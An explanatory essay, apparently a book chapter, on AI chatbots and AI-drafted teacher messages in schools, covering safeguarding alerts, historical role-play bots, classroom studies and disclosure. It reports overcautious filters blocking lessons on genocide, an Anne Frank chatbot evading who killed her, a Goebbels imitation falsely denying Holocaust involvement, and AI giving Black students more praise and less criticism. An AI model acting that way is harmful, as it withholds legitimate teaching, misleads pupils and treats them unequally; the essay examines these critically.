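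Some teachers worry about what the classroom would lose if pupils confided in an AI instead. Molly Josephs, an American high school educator, told ABC News that when young people feel heard and less alone, it changes both the classroom and how they feel in it. A teacher can't give a pupil that experience if the pupil confides in an AI and the school learns of it through an alert. The pupil may also feel tricked if she thought she was talking only to a machine and a member of staff she hardly knows calls her out of class the next day.

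Only 11% of teachers in the 2025 survey had received training on what to do if they suspected that a pupil's use of AI was harming the pupil's wellbeing. Elizabeth Laird, one of the report's authors, said in Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) that the training pupils received was "very basic".

The disagreement depends on what the pupil would have done without the chatbot. It gives a listener to a child who had no adult to tell, but it is a worse listener than the teacher whom another child would have stayed after class to talk to. Nobody knows how many pupils are in each group. The two sides are closer than they seem about what should happen during a lesson, because the chatbot can keep its part short when a teacher is nearby. A long, sympathetic exchange with a chatbot meant to teach food webs is hard to defend in that setting.

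Telling pupils about the alert before they first use the tool would keep them from feeling tricked. The teacher could say, "If you type that you're in danger or very unhappy, Mrs Khan will read it and come and find you." Some pupils will then type less. Others may use the chatbot to tell Mrs Khan something without having to start the conversation, which works only if she does come and find them.

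### When the painful subject is the lesson

Genocide, sex education and death belong in school, so a chatbot that won't discuss them fails as a classroom tool. Safety tests can encourage developers to block such topics. MinorBench's definition of hateful content includes explaining hate symbols or hateful ideologies, so a chatbot with a perfect score couldn't tell a history class what the swastika stood for. The English standards are more sensible here because they call for filtering that takes account of context and age. Teachers still need to try the difficult questions in advance, because a filter that blocks the word "gas" can disrupt a lesson on Auschwitz.

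Chatbots that play historical figures are the hardest case. They appeal to pupils, who often have plenty to ask a person even when they have nothing to ask a textbook. The Norwegian class that talked to a character from *Ghosts* took little risk, since Ibsen had made the character up. A chatbot playing Anne Frank is riskier because she was a real child and real people murdered her.

In January 2025, the German historian Henrik Schönemann tried an Anne Frank chatbot on SchoolAI's platform and asked who was responsible for her death. The chatbot avoided blaming anyone and instead stressed the importance of learning from the past. A guardrail meant to keep the conversation gentle may well have caused this. Gentleness does no harm in most lessons, but here it left the Nazis out of the story. A 2024 UNESCO report described an app whose imitation of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister,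 falsely claimed that he hadn't been intentionally involved in the Holocaust and had tried to prevent violence against Jews.

Better models will make fewer such errors, but part of the problem would remain. A chatbot playing Goebbels must either lie fluently to thirteen-year-olds, as he would have, or misrepresent him. A chatbot that answers every question as Anne Frank has to invent words that aren't in her diary, and she can't object to them.

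The standards generally forbid products from talking as if they were people. They make an exception for role-play that is time-limited, has a teaching purpose and is clearly framed as role-play, and give language practice as the example. Practising a language this way is very different from questioning a chatbot that plays a murdered child. The exception doesn't mention real people or atrocities, so the school has to decide whether to allow this kind of role-play, and in practice the decision often falls to one history teacher.

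For victims and perpetrators of atrocities, it seems wiser to have the chatbot act as an archivist rather than speak as the person. It can tell pupils what Anne Frank wrote about the annexe and give the date of the entry, so the class can check the words in the diary. Pupils can still ask anything, and "she didn't write about that" is a good answer. The chatbot can play less sensitive characters, such as a Victorian bridge-builder.

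The teacher also needs to hear some of the questions, which is a reason to run this activity on the big screen or in pairs. A boy whose family fled a war might ask how Anne slept when she was frightened. An archivist can find a diary entry about the air raids, which would be a good answer to a question about 1943, but only somebody who knows the boy would think to ask him after the lesson how he has been sleeping.

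## When a teacher uses AI to word what a pupil hears

A teacher who can't find a tactful way to ask a boy whose family fled a war how he has been sleeping may ask an AI for the words. This reverses the usual arrangement, because the AI prepares what the teacher tells the pupil. Oversight should be much easier, since a teacher can read every word of a note before sending it, but only a small part of thirty chats running at once. However, a pupil who gets a note from a teacher assumes that the teacher wrote it, whereas someone typing to a chatbot usually knows that a program is answering.

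### Five degrees of assistance

An *AI-assisted message* is one that a teacher says or writes to a pupil after an AI has drafted, reworded or translated it. It is one kind of *AI-mediated communication*, which Jeffrey Hancock, Mor Naaman and Karen Levy defined in 2020. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, summarise their definition as communication between people in which an intelligent agent "modifies, augments or generates messages" for one of them.

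Teachers may use AI for anything from correcting a comma to writing a letter they send without reading, so it helps to sort the cases by how much the AI contributes. In this example, a drama teacher has to tell a girl that she didn't get the part she wanted in the school play.

| Degree | What the AI does | What the teacher does |
|---|---|---|
| Translating | Puts the finished message into Polish | Writes the whole message |
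| Rewording | Makes the teacher's message gentler or simpler | Writes the message and checks the new tone |
| Drafting for editing | Writes a first version | Supplies the facts, then cuts, corrects and adds |
| Drafting for approval | Writes the version that the girl will read | Reads it and agrees to send it |
| Sending unread | Writes the version that the girl will read | Asks for it |

The AI contributes a larger share of the message in each successive row of the table, but its contribution doesn't become steadily harder for the teacher to check. A teacher who knows no Polish can't tell whether the translation means "not this time" or "not good enough". The problem is worse in languages that AI handles badly. In *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands*, Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten teachers in South Africa, and seven described gaps in AI's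 coverage of local languages or traditions that prompting couldn't fix.

Whether a teacher edits the AI's wording or only approves it depends on the teacher, since the software may be identical. A teacher with 28 school reports to finish may edit the first few carefully but only be approving them by the ninth.

### What teachers hand over and what they keep

Xiao and colleagues also interviewed ten teachers in Taiwan and ten in the United States. All thirty interviewees used generative AI often. Ten of them described using it to communicate with parents and pupils. They usually made only small changes to what it produced, and some thought its wording was better than their own.

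One of these was a special-education teacher in Taiwan who had to tell a parent that their child was moving to another school. The boy was autistic and very anxious, and the teacher's mind went blank. ChatGPT suggested taking him to walk round the new school and play there a few times, and gradually pointing out its good points. She followed the advice, and he accepted the move quickly, without the severe distress she had expected.

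The hard conversation was with a parent, however, not a pupil, and much of the evidence on teachers' messages has the same limitation. She also had more than help with wording. ChatGPT gave her a plan, which an experienced colleague might also have suggested, and she knew the boy well enough to judge it. The example that most clearly involves pupils is more ordinary. A South African primary teacher used AI to put textbook ideas into English that beginners could understand.

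Teachers who were less committed to AI had more doubts. For *Relief or displacement?*, Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 teachers in a large American school district that had adopted generative AI early. The teachers welcomed relief from routine work but worried about losing the parts of the job that depend on their own thinking and relationships with pupils. One reviewed everything the AI generated because "you still want it to sound like you".

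People sometimes notice when a message or question has been written with AI. One teacher realised that her principal was using AI when the tone of his messages changed. A high school pupil asked another teacher whether ChatGPT had written some questions about a video. The teacher admitted it, and the pupil said that made sense because the questions were "weirdly worded". A primary teacher expected a few parents to be very upset if they found out that teachers used AI at all.

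The clearest account of where teachers draw the line comes from Farooq and colleagues, who interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one pupil in Punjab, Pakistan, between March and October 2026. They classified how much help from AI each teacher accepted with twelve tasks. Four of these involve messages about or to a pupil:

| Task | No AI | Ideas or checking only | A draft that the teacher edits | Unclear or mixed |
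|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on pupils' work | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Comments on school reports | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Messages to parents | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Encouragement and emotional support | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The researchers attribute most of the pattern to whether the teacher has something to check the AI's work against. A quiz has an answer key, and an essay may have a marking guide. Encouragement can be checked only against what the teacher knows about the pupil, which is rarely written down. The two teachers who accepted help with encouragement both used that knowledge. One told the AI about the pupil's circumstances before accepting any wording, and the other weighed its suggestions against the pupil's situation.

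The explanation doesn't account for three teachers in government schools who refused to let AI mark quizzes even though the quizzes had answer keys. They thought marking should show the teacher's own effort, or expected pupils to see AI marking as a shortcut. If pupils look for a teacher's effort in quiz marking, they probably also look for it in kind words.

These are small numbers, and they record what teachers said they did or would do. Nobody checked their messages.

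### Stories that prepare a child for a situation

Some messages to pupils take a long time to prepare. A Social Story, which Carol Gray developed in the early 1990s, is a short text that describes an unfamiliar situation to an autistic child and explains what people will expect. To prepare a pupil who disliked noisy shopping malls, one practitioner spent a day at the mall photographing the café and the pupil's friends and teachers, then printing and assembling the pictures.

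*AI-Assisted Social Story Intervention for Special Education* (Enkhjargal, Lalwani and Salam, 2026) describes AdaptED Stories, a web application that drafts such stories. The practitioner fills in a profile of the child, including reading level, preferred sentence length, interests and goals. A language model then writes the text, which the practitioner can edit or regenerate and must approve before the system draws any pictures. The pictures show a cartoon version of the child as the main character, and the practitioner checks each one. A synthetic child's voice then reads the story aloud while the practitioner and child follow it together.

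Seven special-education practitioners in the United Arab Emirates tried the system in online sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. They rated the quality of newly generated text at 4.57 out of 5 and said it needed little editing.

Many of the practitioners' complaints were about details that only someone who knew the child could have supplied. One pointed out that a happy child might clap or only smile slightly, while the pictures used the same generic expressions for everyone. Another said that a scene looked like a school in the United States. One follow-up activity involved talking, which would be difficult for a child who hardly speaks. Enkhjargal and colleagues conclude that letting practitioners review a draft isn't enough, and that the system should ask for more of this knowledge before it writes. The teacher in Punjab who began by describing the pupil's circumstances had reached the same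 conclusion.

All the pupils in the test were fictional, so the ratings show that practitioners liked the drafts, but not that a story written this way would help a real child cope with a visit to the mall. The researchers also didn't measure the time saved, though using the system is very likely faster than spending a day taking photographs.

### Tutors who check each message

Online tutoring provides better evidence on what happens to pupils, because tutor and pupil communicate by typing and the software can record every draft.

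*Tutor CoPilot* (2024), by Rose Wang and colleagues, describes a tool that suggests replies for human tutors to use during a session. The tutor chooses from several and can draw on what they know about the pupil. American teachers compared the model's replies with tutors' original replies and rated the model's higher on every measure, including care and how human they sounded. In an early pilot, the suggestions took more than 30 seconds to arrive, which frustrated the tutors and must have felt long to a waiting child.

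A high rating for care from an outside reader has limited value, because the reader can judge whether a reply is warm and patient, but not whether it mentions what the pupil was worried about last week.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the British maths platform Eedi, reports a randomised trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools in the United Kingdom. LearnLM is a version of Gemini that Google trained further for teaching. Over seven weeks, the platform provided help whenever a pupil got the first question of a short unit wrong. For 91 pupils, this help was always a pre-written hint. The other 74 chatted with a tutor, and the platform randomly chose for each session whether the tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them.

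The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, had to approve, edit or replace each draft before it went to the pupil and revise it until they would be happy to send it as their own. The table shows the share of pupils who succeeded afterwards, adjusted for how well they had done before.

| Help after a wrong answer | Second try at the same question | Any remaining question in the unit | First question of the next unit |
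|---|---|---|---|
| Hint written in advance | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a tutor checking | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

On the last measure, the best test of whether learning carried over to a new topic, LearnLM was 5.5 percentage points ahead of the human tutors. The uncertainty range is from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead, and the researchers estimated a 93.6% chance that LearnLM was really better. The safer conclusion is that pupils did at least about as well with LearnLM's checked drafts as with a tutor's own messages.

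Tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. When they edited a draft, they often changed a word or an emoji, and half of their edits affected no more than 59 characters. A later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

Tutors most often edited LearnLM's drafts to change the pace (44.3% of edits), usually because the draft kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. Another 19.5% of edits, affecting about one draft in twenty, changed the tone or persona. LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions, so it couldn't greet returning pupils as familiar, as one tutor liked to do by writing, "Oh Sarah, it's you again. Hi!" Another tutor found LearnLM's emojis "a bit fake" and thought that pupils noticed.

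These messages were about mathematics. LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely mistake, and the tutor could recognise a bad draft at once. If a message about fractions has a small flaw, the pupil asks again, but a pupil who is grieving or ashamed may just stop replying. If the subject were a parent's illness, a tutor would surely change the tone of more than one draft in twenty.

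The trial also had no group that received LearnLM's drafts unchecked, so it can't show how much the checking contributed. Tutors may check less carefully in ordinary use. When asked to choose LearnLM's most useful feature, 14 of the 17 tutors chose being able to support several pupils at once, and each extra pupil leaves less time to read each draft.

### When AI supplies the teacher's materials

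Tutors in that trial had to look at every draft. Teachers who don't have to may be less thorough. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the Turkish trial of chatbots that withhold answers, has since tested the effect of giving AI to teachers. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a June 2026 paper by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, reports a ten-week experiment in spring 2025 with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of private middle and high schools in Turkey. The researchers randomly chose which teachers received a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum.

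Pupils whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Average attainment didn't change. *Efficient ≠ Good*, a critical commentary by the educational psychologist Paul Kirschner, reports that among pupils of the weaker teachers (those whose classes had lower marks beforehand), attainment fell by 0.129 standard deviations and confidence by 0.183. Stronger teachers' pupils showed no reliable harm.

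In about two-thirds of their conversations with the assistant, teachers requested materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams. A typical conversation contained two prompts, which suggests that teachers approved the assistant's drafts more often than they edited them.

Sungu suspects that pupils missed the teacher's own style. "When you start using AI-generated material, you're losing your personal voice," he told Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*. That is a guess, since the researchers neither watched lessons nor examined the materials. Duller worksheets alone would produce the same result. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI tools, so the experiment measured the effect of adding this particular assistant to existing AI use.

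A worksheet on the Ottoman Empire goes to the whole class and isn't personal, so the study offers little direct evidence about notes to one pupil. If Sungu is right about voice, the loss should be greater in a personal message, where voice matters more, but if the problem was poor worksheets, the finding hardly applies. The detail about the two prompts is the most relevant to personal notes, because it shows how little attention busy teachers may give a draft when nobody requires them to check it.

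Even careful checking can miss a fault that shows up only when a teacher compares comments across a class. Barshay points to a related finding that AI "gives more praise, less criticism to Black students". In a single comment, extra praise looks like kindness, and a teacher would have no reason to change it. But a pupil who hears less criticism also learns less about how to improve, and may not find out until later that the essay wasn't very good.

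A teacher can check for this by asking for feedback on the same essay twice, with a different name or description of the pupil each time, and comparing the two. Leaving out names and backgrounds is simpler, though an essay about a pupil's own family may give the model the same information. Nobody seems to have tested whether the wording of personal notes also varies in this way, but a teacher who uses AI to write them would be wise to read several side by side.

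### A note to a bereaved pupil

Daniel is thirteen. The grandmother who brought him up died on Friday, and his form teacher wants a note waiting for him when he comes back. She types the facts into a chatbot and gets four polished sentences, including one about grief being a journey and one about her door always being open.

She deletes the line about a journey. Her door is in fact locked most of the day because she teaches in three different rooms, so she tells him where to find her at lunch. She adds that his grandmother once told her at a parents' evening about the dinners he cooks on Sundays, and that Tuesday's history test can wait.

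There is an argument that even this edited note wrongs him:

1. The note matters to Daniel as a sign that his teacher has been thinking about him.
2. An AI draft replaces that thinking.
3. Daniel would mind if he knew.
4. So it wrongs him to send the note as the teacher's own.

The first premise is true only of the sentences meant to comfort Daniel. He needs to know about the test and where his teacher will be at lunch, whoever worded the note. Even the sympathy might not have to be in her own words, since people keep printed sympathy cards for years although a stranger wrote the verse. But everybody knows that the verse came with the card, and the sender takes credit only for choosing and signing it, whereas Daniel will assume that his teacher wrote every sentence herself.

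Whether the draft replaces her thinking depends on what she does with it. Here she noticed which sentences were false or empty and remembered the Sunday dinners, and having something to disagree with may have helped her start. Without a draft, a teacher whose mind has gone blank may write no note at all. But searching for the right words is one way people think about somebody, and a fluent draft makes it easy to stop early. The second premise applies to a note that a teacher approves at a glance, but not to Daniel's.

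The evidence for the third premise is indirect. Farooq and colleagues cite papers, including *Will AI Console Me when I Lose my Pet?*, in which people trusted a sender less when they learned that AI had helped, and took it as a sign of low effort and insincerity. They also cite research in which users of AI writing tools found them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages to people they were close to. The one pupil they interviewed was more forgiving, and accepted AI wording if it conveyed the teacher's own reading of the work, but objected to feedback that the teacher had pasted in without reading. If Daniel feels the same way, he would accept this note but resent one his teacher hadn't read.

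Daniel might mind learning that his teacher had asked the deputy head to look over her wording, but few people would say that she had wronged him. His minding is evidence of a wrong only if he has a good reason to mind, and the best reason would be that the note implies he got more attention than he did.

So the argument is weak against this note, though it is strong against a condolence note that the teacher approves at a glance or sends unread. She could still avoid most of the difficulty by writing her own draft first. "I'm so sorry about your gran. I don't really know what to say" is a perfectly good note for a thirteen-year-old to read. If she is afraid of hurting him, she can then ask the AI whether any sentence might be hurtful, which limits its help to rewording.

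### Whether to tell the pupil

The teachers in Punjab disagreed about disclosure, mostly because they made different predictions about what pupils would think. One would always tell them, since they recognise AI-generated text anyway. Another expected pupils to dismiss the whole response as AI and conclude that it couldn't help them improve, yet supported telling them about marking based on a set of criteria, where the teacher could explain the method. A third accepted disclosure for assessment, but not for welcome notes and personal remarks meant to show care. A fourth would tell older pupils and shield younger ones. (She also expected parents who discovered AI-written messages to decide that the school didn't care about their child.)

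One reason for teachers to tell pupils about their AI use is that pupils may find out by themselves. The pupil in the study said that discovering undisclosed use would be a reason to go to somebody else for help. For a pupil whose grandmother has just died, losing trust in a teacher would be a serious further loss, and four well-worded sentences are a small benefit by comparison. Teachers who hide their own AI use would also find it hard to justify expecting pupils to admit to theirs.

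One argument against telling Daniel is that the label "written with AI" could mislead him. It would apply equally to a note that nobody had read before sending, and he would probably assume his was one of those. The label would also draw his attention away from what the note says about his grandmother and towards software, at a time when he has enough to think about.

Farooq and colleagues propose that teachers state what they reviewed, such as which marking criteria they used and which comments they rewrote. This works well for feedback on an essay because it shows the pupil the teacher's effort, which a bare AI label hides. It would be badly out of place in a condolence note, because a bereaved child does not want to read which sentences the teacher revised.

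General notice works better for personal messages. In the LearnLM trial, researchers told pupils beforehand that their tutors might use AI, but the screen didn't show in which sessions. A teacher could likewise tell a class in September that she sometimes uses AI to help with wording, that she reads everything before she sends it, and that anyone may ask whether she used it. This is honest only if she does read everything and answers truthfully when Daniel asks. It may also make some pupils suspicious of notes she wrote herself. If she would be embarrassed to tell Daniel that she used AI, she has a good reason to write the note without it.

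### What happens to the pupil's details

To get the draft, Daniel's teacher told a company's chatbot about a death in his family. How long the company keeps that text, who can read it and whether it may train models on it depend on the account's terms and settings. These can differ a lot between an account the school pays for and a free one on the teacher's phone. Deleting the conversation from her screen may not remove every copy. Daniel had no say in this, and he won't know it happened unless she tells him.

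Some of the teachers Dangol and colleagues interviewed had set themselves rules. One pasted in only the text of a pupil's assignment, leaving out the name, any personal information and even drawings. He therefore couldn't just scan the page, and sometimes preferred to mark the work himself. Another entered the test scores of pupils with special needs without identifying them. A third used her school account so that the district could look at everything she had done.

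Other details can still identify a pupil after the teacher removes the name. A small town may have only one thirteen-year-old boy whose grandmother brought him up and died last Friday.

AdaptED Stories would pose a more serious version of this problem if schools used it with real children. A profile can include a child's name, photograph, date of birth and diagnosis, as well as their parents' details, and the system relies on other companies' AI models to write the stories and turn the photograph into a cartoon. Enkhjargal and colleagues suggest that practitioners should control what goes to outside services, and that the system should use identifiable pictures and behaviour records only if somebody opts in. They also suggest exploring models that run on the institution's own computers, so that the data stays there.

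The details that make a message personal are often the ones that identify the pupil. A Social Story needs such details from the start, but a short note can be drafted without them. Daniel's teacher could have asked for a note to "a thirteen-year-old whose grandmother has died" and added the Sunday dinners by hand. If the message concerns something a pupil has disclosed, such as abuse, the teacher should keep even a nameless version out of a general chatbot and ask the safeguarding lead what to say.
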